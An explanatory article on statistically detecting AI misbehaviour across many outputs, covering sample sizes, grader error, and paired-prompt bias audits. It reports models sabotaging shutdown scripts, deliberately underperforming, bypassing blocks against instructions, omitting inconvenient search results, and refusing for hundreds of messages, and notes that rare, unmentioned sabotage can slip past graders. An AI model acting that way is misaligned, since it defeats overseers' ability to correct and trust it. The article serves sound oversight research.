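# Statistical detection of AI misbehaviour that no single transcript reveals

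## Why one transcript is not enough

Statistical detection of AI misbehaviour is the search for harmful patterns that appear only when someone counts across many outputs of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Model developers, government testing institutes and outside researchers do this using transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one interaction with a model: the request, the answer, any visible reasoning, and any calls to outside tools such as a search engine. Because the methods need only outputs, a customer or regulator can use many of them without seeing inside the model.

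Reviewers and automated scanners still mostly judge one transcript or program at a time. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) criticizes security tests of AI-written code on these grounds, because most check whether one sample is vulnerable and few check whether the same flaw recurs. Judging items individually works for many problems. For example, one transcript is enough if it shows a model giving a stranger a working recipe for poison. But this method becomes unreliable when a well-behaved model might have produced the same item.

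### An answer is a random draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the same model, given the same prompt, can write a sound program in one run and a flawed one in another.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the most likely token, doesn't fully remove the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The responses differed because servers process requests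 in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded.

A model's individual answers vary, but the rate of a behaviour can stay nearly constant. The rate is the share of outputs, under stated conditions, that show the behaviour. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same 851 competitive-programming tasks and asked each model for three independent programs per task. They ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that report memory errors and arithmetic overflows as they happen. The share of programs with such an error was 8.6%, 9.6% and 9.8% for the three models. No model's rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points from one round of programs to the next.

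Whether 9% is high depends on the baseline, the rate to expect if nothing is wrong. Mahmud and colleagues could measure a baseline because human programmers had solved the same tasks, and 2.6% of the human programs set off the sanitizers. Some of the gap came from the models failing more of the tests. After adjusting for this, they still found that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of an error.

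Every rate also depends on the grader, whatever labels each output as good or bad, so anyone who quotes a flaw rate should name the grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts graders into code, other models and humans. Code is cheap and repeatable but brittle, models are flexible but need calibrating against people, and people are slow and expensive. Graders can disagree widely. Mahmud and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that searches for inputs that would make the code fail. Among 4,962 programs that had run at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker 1,280, but only 120 programs were on both lists. The model checker also reversed the ranking, with human code failing more often than AI code where it could reach a verdict. This is partly because it tries inputs the tasks rule out, and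 it timed out or gave up on many programs.

### What one flawed program is worth

In an invented example, a coding assistant writes flawed programs 20% of the time for most customers and 28% of the time for one group, and nobody outside knows this. The baseline is 20%, and the effect size, meaning how large the difference is, is 8 percentage points. The null hypothesis, which an investigator tries to rule out, is that the group also gets flawed programs 20% of the time.

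If a customer from the group presents one flawed program, the standard measure of how strongly it supports the suspicion is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observation if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the null hypothesis is true.

- A flawed program: 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.4
- A sound program: 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9

The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 100 that the assistant shortchanges this group should now be at 1.4 to 100, close to where they started.

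If the outputs are independent, their ratios multiply, so it is easier to add logarithms. When the suspicion is true, each new program adds on average

0.28 × ln 1.4 + 0.72 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0184

to the log of the evidence. Evidence of 100 to 1 requires a total of ln 100 ≈ 4.605, and 4.605 / 0.0184 comes to about 250 programs. A direct check gives the same answer. Out of 250 programs at the 28% rate, about 70 are flawed and 180 sound, and 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.9¹⁸⁰ ≈ 98. Had the assistant been fair, about 50 would have been flawed, and the same product would come out near 1/70, decent evidence of innocence.

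Even then, the sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 100 has only reached even odds. The figure of 250 is also optimistic, because the investigator in this example knows both rates in advance. In practice, the investigator must also estimate the baseline, which requires a larger sample.

Investigators often work with a fixed sample and a threshold instead. Suppose this investigator has 50 programs from the group and raises the alarm if 16 or more are flawed. If the assistant is fair, luck alone produces a false positive about 3% of the time. If the assistant is unfair, the alarm goes off only 31% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises the power to 55% but also raises the false positive rate to 11%, so with 50 programs no threshold gives both high power and few false positives.

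Real studies can also have too little statistical power. Mahmud and colleagues tried adding two clean human programs to the prompt as examples, on a subset of their tasks. The flaw rate fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, but it is unclear whether the examples helped. The new prompt had produced only 20 flawed programs, and the researchers calculated that a sample this small could only reveal a cut of about half or more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this calculation to find out whether a test can answer its question. It argues that evaluations are experiments, and that most of the field has ignored how other sciences plan theirs.

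Reading the transcript more skilfully does not solve these problems. In the invented case, a flawed program written for a member of the group has the same kind of flaw as one written for anyone else, so an expert could find every bug in it and still not know which of the two rates produced it. The one exception is when a model's visible reasoning states a motive. If the assistant writes that it will skip a safety check because of who the customer is, one transcript is enough to start an investigation, though it doesn't show how often this happens. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on diagnosing the causes of bad actions, relies on such reasoning for hypotheses but notes that it isn't always a faithful account of what drives the behaviour.

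### Alarming transcripts with ordinary causes

A single transcript can also mislead by looking far worse than it is. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test on an early version of the model. An automated auditor gave the model fake search results reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability research amid a scandal. The user could not see these results. The model wrote a cheerful summary of progress in interpretability that left out the scandal.

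Read on its own, this transcript appears to show a model covering up for its maker. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to hijack a model. That training teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs, and these outputs were fake. Internal activity associated with prompt injection supported this explanation, as did other transcripts in which the model ignored, also without comment, a planted instruction to write in capital letters, where it had no one to protect. The explanation doesn't fully excuse the model, because a feature that Anthropic's researchers had labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, and they called that undesirable.

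Shutdown resistance is a more contested case. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve maths problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script. A transcript of that looks like evidence of a survival instinct. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times under each set of instructions. With no instruction about shutdown, the model went straight ahead and triggered the shutdown in 7% of runs. That rose to 84% with an instruction to comply, and to 100% with a statement that the shutdown order took priority over the maths. It stayed at 100% when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour more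 simply than a drive to survive.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that the model may well have reasoned that staying on would help it finish the job, and that the clearer order merely outweighed this reasoning. The commenter found the reasoning itself worrying. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. They also found that the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. The dispute is still open, but both sides are arguing from rates under varied conditions, which a single transcript of a model disabling a script could not provide.

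*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who diagnose such behaviour, lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. The examples were chosen to prove a point, so they don't show how often alarm is justified. Some of the explanations are also disputed. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* objected strongly to the claim that confusion fully explains why OpenAI's o3 underperformed on purpose in one test, citing more detailed experiments in which the consequences described to the model affected its behaviour. Some investigations do find misbehaviour. After a set of real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were operating on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

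Researchers mostly distinguish between possible causes of misbehaviour by changing the conditions and measuring how the rate changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to make a small change to a software library whose many existing errors blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model got around the block, against its instructions. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers removed errors, as would be expected if the model was avoiding effort. They called the behaviour laziness and found no substantial evidence that the model was hiding anything.

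### Four patterns that only a collection shows

Sometimes the sign of a problem is a property that no reader of a single transcript would think to check, such as its length. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, collected 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. When its researchers plotted transcript lengths, about 30% of one model's transcripts clustered at around 800 messages. In these, the model had spent nearly the whole attempt repeating that it could not comply. One such transcript could be dismissed as an oddity, but with so many, the institute could not determine what the model was able to do.

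That model's refusals were at least visible to anyone who opened the file. Four kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect because each transcript can look ordinary throughout.

**Unequal treatment** means that the same request gets worse work depending on who asks, as with the coding assistant in the invented example. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that changing a single character in a prompt can flip the resulting code from secure to vulnerable, so comparing two outputs is barely better than reading one. Investigators therefore use many pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected detail, and count how many decisions flip in each direction.

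**Drift** is an unintended change in behaviour between versions of a model. Suppose the old version flatters users in 4% of replies and the new one does so in 6%. Any single flattering reply could have come from either version. Developers look for drift by giving both versions the same prompts and testing whether the outputs differ, or by replaying real past conversations through the new version before release.

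**Sabotage at a low rate** is hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. If 20% of a model's programs have accidental flaws and it plants one in another 1%, a reviewer sees 21% flawed programs and can't tell which flaws were planted. Anthropic had a grader model read 1,000 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 versions taking dangerous-capability tests, looking for deliberate underperformance. Leaving aside one test with many open refusals, a researcher reviewed the flagged transcripts and attributed every flag to grader error. Anthropic added that sufficiently subtle sabotage, never mentioned in the reasoning, would probably have gone undetected, though it thought this unlikely in models of that generation. Statistical detection compares the model's error rate with that of a trusted reference model, or with its own rate when it has nothing to gain. This works only if the model doesn't recognise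 the test and behave well because of it.

**Harm or abuse spread over many conversations** may involve no bad answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes competitors who extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own models on them. A typical prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which is a normal request, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. To find patterns like this, analysts use software to cluster similar transcripts, then investigate clusters that are too large, or whose accounts are too alike, to be a coincidence.

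## How many outputs it takes to see a small rate

The number of outputs an investigator needs depends mainly on whether a well-behaved model ever shows the behaviour in question. If it never does, a single confirmed case proves the problem exists, and the investigator needs only enough outputs to find one. If it sometimes does, as with flawed code, the investigator has to measure the gap between the suspect model's rate and the well-behaved model's, which can take more than a hundred times as many outputs.

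### Behaviour that never occurs innocently

Suppose that a coding assistant plants a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program, at some small rate p, and that no honest assistant ever would. One output is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one backdoor, this has to fall to 5%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

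n ≈ −ln 0.05 / p ≈ 3 / p

If one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, checking about 3,000 programs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 99% chance requires about 4.6/p programs, where p is the backdoor rate, or 4,600 in this case.

The same formula gives an upper limit when no cases turn up. If n outputs contain none, the investigator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety teams use it for side effects that no trial patient had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that it also works for subgroups, though the limit is much higher. If 3,000 clean programs include 150 written for one group of customers, the limit is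 0.1% overall but 2% for that group.

The rule also assumes that the search would catch every case. For trials that report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If a grader catches only a share s of the real cases, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). Anthropic searched 1,000 Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts and found no confirmed cases of hidden underperformance. This puts the rate below roughly 0.3% if the grader was perfect, 0.6% if it catches half of all cases, and 3% if it catches a tenth.

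Even a low limit on the rate can leave many cases in deployment. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 outputs without misbehaving, but will produce about 100 cases in every million outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from small tests by estimating each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, even if the model behaved well when first given that prompt. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts sampled, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger samples.

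In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. A forecast that rests on ten prompts is sensitive to which prompts were in the test, and the method assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompt. Most of the experiments also used direct access to the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often don't have.

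Other researchers look for more efficient ways to produce examples of a rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares such methods, and no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the model misbehaves and fine-tuning it on the misbehaving outputs. Finding each of the first examples still takes about 1/p outputs, where p is the original model's rate of misbehaviour. The fine-tuned copy helps researchers see what the behaviour looks like, but its rate of misbehaviour isn't an estimate of p.

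### Behaviour that honest models show too

When innocent cases occur, the investigator compares two groups of outputs and asks whether their rates differ by more than luck would explain. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an estimate. With n independent outputs in each group and true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

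A test at 5% significance raises the alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the alarm would go off only half the time, since luck shrinks a difference as often as it enlarges it. For 80% power the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the two-proportion formula:

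n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives a more general version that also covers graded scores and repeated answers. For the invented coding assistant, with flaw rates of 20% and 28%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3616 / 0.0064, or about 440 programs per group. The table also shows how many programs the investigator would need from the suspect group alone if the baseline were already known to be exactly 20%.

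| Rates compared | Outputs per group | Outputs if the baseline is known |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 28% | 440 | 210 |
| 20% and 24% | 1,680 | 820 |
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 | 12,700 |

The number of outputs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The last row shows rare sabotage hidden among accidental flaws. If honest programs never had flaws, about 300 outputs would probably be enough to detect a 1% sabotage rate. When 20% of honest programs have flaws, detecting an increase of one percentage point takes 51,200 outputs across the two groups.

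Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the 2.8 rule to a real test of 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needed. For a small open model that gave the well-behaved answer about 95% of the time, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points. When the same model answered without first reasoning, or when Kaplan used a second model, the well-behaved share was 63% to 85% and the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. Answers vary more in these cases because p(1 − p) grows as a rate approaches 50%. Kaplan calculated that detecting a 5-point change in them would take 50 to 140 questions.

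Kaplan also checked the test's false positive rate by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the expected 5%. Many published comparisons give readers no way to judge their false positive rate. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

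### Graders that make mistakes

A grader's mistakes distort results most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader flags 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and 1% of innocent outputs (its false alarm rate). In a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent outputs. Only 0.9% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

Another grader could recheck the flagged transcripts. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first grader's, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms would remain. But similar models may well misjudge the same odd transcripts, and then the second check helps much less.

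An investigator who wants only the rate, and doesn't need to know which outputs are bad, can correct for the grader's mistakes. If θ is the true rate, TPR the sensitivity (true positive rate) and FPR the false alarm rate (false positive rate), the grader flags a share

f = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

θ = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

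If a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 26% of programs, the true rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%. This correction removes the bias but can't restore the information lost to grading errors. The same grader would flag 32.4% of programs in a group whose true rate was 28%. The two groups' flag rates would then differ by only 6.4 points, although their true rates differ by 8, so the investigator would need about 790 programs per group instead of the 440 needed with an error-free grader.

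*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction must assume the grader beats guessing. Otherwise TPR − FPR, which the correction divides by, is zero or negative. If the grader is only slightly better than guessing, TPR − FPR is small, and dividing by it magnifies every other error.

The grader's error rates are also estimates, usually from a set of outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With n graded outputs, and with m₀ innocent and m₁ guilty outputs in the labelled set, it is approximately

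[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals that didn't account for the grader's mistakes almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. Intervals that accounted for both sources of error contained it about 95% of the time.

For rare behaviours, the second term makes the correction nearly useless. In the 1-in-10,000 example, if the investigator believes the false alarm rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.12%, twelve times too high. If the false alarm rate is really 0.9%, the corrected rate is negative and is usually set to zero. To separate the real cases from false alarms by three standard errors, people would have to label about 11 million innocent outputs, which is far more work than reading all 10,089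 flags.

The same problem affects tests meant to certify that a model is safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance. It calculates the share of outputs the grader would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the tolerance, then sets the passing mark below that share to allow for uncertainty about the grader. With a tolerance of 5% and a grader that flags 90% of guilty outputs and 10% of innocent ones, that share is 14%. If the investigator has 10,000 graded outputs but estimated the grader's error rates from only 100 innocent and 100 guilty examples, the formula lowers the passing mark to about 9.3%. A perfect model would fail, because the grader would flag 10% of its outputs. With 1,000 innocent examples, the mark rises to 12.4%, and a good model can pass.

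Estimates can also go wrong when the grader makes different mistakes on different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a comparison on biology questions in which Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with one shared set of error rates, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A different method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

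Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel when it rates one model before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same. Constant biases are more plausible for two versions of one model than for Gemma and Qwen, but a new version can write in a different style that changes how the grader rates it. The obvious way to check for this is to label some outputs from each version by hand.

The choice of grader is a source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders' average verdicts accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In Messing's safety and political applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to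 70% too small.

Kaplan, by contrast, found that the grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise. But Kaplan measured how often one grader changed its label on a second reading, which is weak evidence of whether another grader would agree. In Messing's safety example, using three graders and three versions of the grading prompt roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

### Adding up weak suspicions

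When sabotage looks like ordinary error, a human or model reviewer may never be able to flag it confidently, but can still give every output a suspicion score. Suppose that scores for honest work average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for sabotaged work average 1 with the same spread. A single score is then weak evidence of sabotage. A threshold that flags 5% of honest work catches only 26% of sabotaged work, and if 1% of outputs are sabotaged, about 5% of the flagged outputs are actually sabotaged.

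Averaging the scores is more useful. If a share ε of the outputs is sabotaged, the expected average rises from 0 to ε, while the standard error of an average of n scores is about 1/√n. The average is then expected to sit three standard errors above the baseline when ε√n = 3, so

n = 9 / ε²

If 10% of outputs are sabotaged, it takes about 900 outputs before the average is expected to be three standard errors above an honest model's. If 1% are sabotaged, it takes about 90,000. Luck alone would push an honest model's average that high about once in 740 tests. An alarm set at three standard errors would miss the saboteur about half the time, because its average would fall below the expected value that often. An alarm set at 1.96 standard errors would catch it about 84% of the time.

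These numbers apply when the baseline is known. An investigator who has to estimate it from an equal number of a trusted model's outputs needs twice as many outputs from each model, 1,800 or 180,000. An investigator who knows the exact shape of both score distributions can use about 40% fewer outputs by giving high scores extra weight, but the number needed still grows with the inverse square of the sabotage rate.

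A small error in the baseline can do more harm than a shortage of outputs. At a 1% rate, sabotage shifts the average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the suspect model's tasks were slightly harder than the trusted model's, or its style slightly less familiar to the reviewer, the average could shift by more than that without any sabotage. Collecting 90,000 outputs would then only make the investigator more confident in a false accusation. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored the choice of grader and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. Giving both models the same tasks and hiding from the reviewer which model did the work can remove some of these differences.

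Even a sound result doesn't identify the sabotaged outputs, and a model that sabotages rarely enough can stay below any fixed alarm.

### Many answers to the same prompt

The calculations so far treat every output as independent. Investigators often sample the same prompt many times, though, and some prompts invite a behaviour much more than others. Ten answers to one prompt then tell the investigator less than one answer to each of ten prompts. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

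design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent outputs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers a case where the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ equal to 1/3. With 100 prompts and 10 answers to each, the design effect is 4, so the 1,000 outputs are equivalent to 250 independent ones. With 100 answers to each prompt, the 10,000 outputs are equivalent to 294. More repeats of these 100 prompts cannot raise that figure above 300. An investigator taking 10 answers per prompt would need 176 prompts in each group to match the 440 independent programs per group in the coding example.

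Related questions cause the same loss. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the whole test is about as precise as 1,000 independent questions. Kaplan likewise treats the six wordings of each question as one question.

Repeated answers can still be worth collecting. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. When two models answered the same questions, the varying answers were usually the larger source. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points with one answer per question and no question-by-question comparison. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced it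 to between 2 and 4 points. McNemar's test is the appropriate question-by-question comparison for single yes-or-no decisions.

Averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, so it helps most when the investigator cares only about those questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

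Repeating prompts also weakens the rule of three. Suppose 1,000 clean outputs come from 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. The rule appears to limit the rate to 0.3%. But if certain prompts reliably trigger the behaviour and the rest never do, the investigator has effectively run only ten trials, and up to 26% of prompts could be triggers.

### Testing many suspicions at once

An investigator usually has more than one suspicion to test. Someone who compares 200 customer groups with the baseline, each at 5% significance, should expect about 10 false positives even if the assistant is fair.

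The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each group's p-value must now be at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The correction moderately increases the number of programs needed. The 1.96 in the two-proportion formula becomes 3.66, so detecting 28% against 20% takes about 1,150 programs per group instead of 440.

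If missing a real problem would be worse than chasing a few false ones, the investigator can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and sorts these values from smallest to largest. With 200 tests, it then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / 200, where q is the tolerated share, and declares the first k results significant.

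With q = 10%, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0019, and all the others are above their limits. The procedure keeps four groups, while Bonferroni keeps only the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related tests. The procedure suits a first screening. The investigator can then test the four groups again on new outputs, with a Bonferroni correction for only four tests.

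New outputs also matter because the most striking of many results is usually partly due to luck. Kaplan first tested a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice for seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, then picked the two with the clearest changes for further study. For one of these, self-interest, the share of well-behaved answers had dropped by about 18 percentage points, but on newly written questions the drop was 12 points. Combining all the behaviours into one test can miss such changes, as the combined score for all seven had not moved.

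An investigator can try several graders or prompts and publish only the clearest result, so some of the extra tests never appear in a report. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues, who varied the model and prompt used to label data and found that 31% of hypotheses led to wrong conclusions. Someone who chose the setup deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects. Investigators can prevent this by fixing the grader, the prompt and the groups before looking at any outputs. Fixing the sample size in advance prevents the false positives that multiply when they check the results every day and stop at the first significant one. Tests built to allow stopping at any time avoid this problem.

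## Paired prompts: changing one detail and counting the decisions that flip

For at least fifty years, social scientists have tested employers for unequal treatment by sending them matched applications. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White or African-American name. Résumés with White names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African-American names got one for about every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, a difference in qualifications could not explain the gap.

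*Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024) adapts this method to models that assess job applicants. Models are easier to test than employers. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and compared averages. If a model has no memory between requests, an investigator can submit one résumé twice and change only the name. The two prompts are a counterfactual pair, meaning they are identical except for one feature that should not change the answer. If the model's decisions differ, the pair is discordant.

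### McNemar's test

A model will approve a strong loan application and reject a weak one under almost any name. If an investigator put White names on one set of applications and Black names on a different set, one set might contain more strong applications by luck, which could hide a small bias or look like one. With pairs, every application appears in both sets, so the two sets are equally strong.

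In an invented example, an investigator submits 1,000 loan applications in two versions, A and B, which differ only in the applicant's name.

| | B approved | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approved | 520 | 70 | 590 |
| A rejected | 30 | 380 | 410 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The model approved 59% of the A versions and 55% of the B versions. In 900 pairs it made the same decision twice, and these pairs don't help to show which version it prefers. Of the 100 discordant pairs, 70 favoured A and 30 favoured B. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs, the test statistic is

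χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16

Luck alone produces a value this high less than once in 10,000 tests. An investigator who ignored the pairing and compared 59% with 55% as if they came from separate applicants would get a p-value of about 0.07 and could not rule out luck.

Pairing also reduces the number of outputs needed. If d is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the difference between the two approval rates, a test at 5% significance with 80% power needs about

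n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

pairs. In the example, d is 0.10 and δ is 0.04, so n is about 480 pairs, or 960 outputs. With separate applicants, the two-proportion formula gives about 2,400 outputs per group, or 4,800 in total. The saving shrinks as d grows, and it disappears if the model's two decisions on an application are no more alike than its decisions on two random applications.

The χ² approximation is poor with fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, but investigators can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead. Five discordant pairs that all favour A have a p-value of 0.06, so the exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach 5% significance, however many pairs match.

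One discordant pair is weak evidence of bias. If a model approves a borderline application half the time, it will give different answers to two identical copies half the time. These random flips are equally likely in either direction, so they add noise to the test but don't favour either version.

### An automated search for unstated biases

McNemar's test works only on a detail that someone has thought to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the guessing. They look for details that change a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its visible reasoning. Their pipeline has six steps:

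1. Software converts each application into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the applications into 10 clusters with similar embeddings. The researchers take three applications from each cluster.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes details that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone of writing. It never sees the tested model's answers. For each detail, it writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening or reversing it.
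3. GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions to write two versions of each application. Another model discards a hypothesis if its versions differ in other ways too.
4. GPT-5-mini checks whether the tested model's reasoning cites the detail as a factor in the decision. Merely repeating it doesn't count. The pipeline drops any detail cited in more than 30% of responses, first on the original applications and later on the discordant pairs.
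5. McNemar's test compares the discordant pairs in each direction, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of hypotheses.
6. The pipeline starts with about 200 applications and doubles the sample at each stage, stopping early when a result is clear.

The researchers use O'Brien-Fleming limits, which are very strict at first, to keep the repeated checks from producing extra false positives. With 50 hypotheses, the corrected threshold on the full sample is p = 0.001. A result would need a p-value of about 5 in 100 billion a quarter of the way through the sample and about 3 in a million halfway through. The pipeline also drops a hypothesis if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together these rules saved about a third of the computation.

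The researchers tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The résumés were real, while the loan and university applications were synthetic.

| Task | Applications | Models favouring women | Models favouring minority applicants |
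|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The racial effects were the opposite of those Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. The search also found effects that earlier researchers had not looked for. Three models approved more loans when the application was in fluent English, two favoured a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish. The 52 reported effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0.

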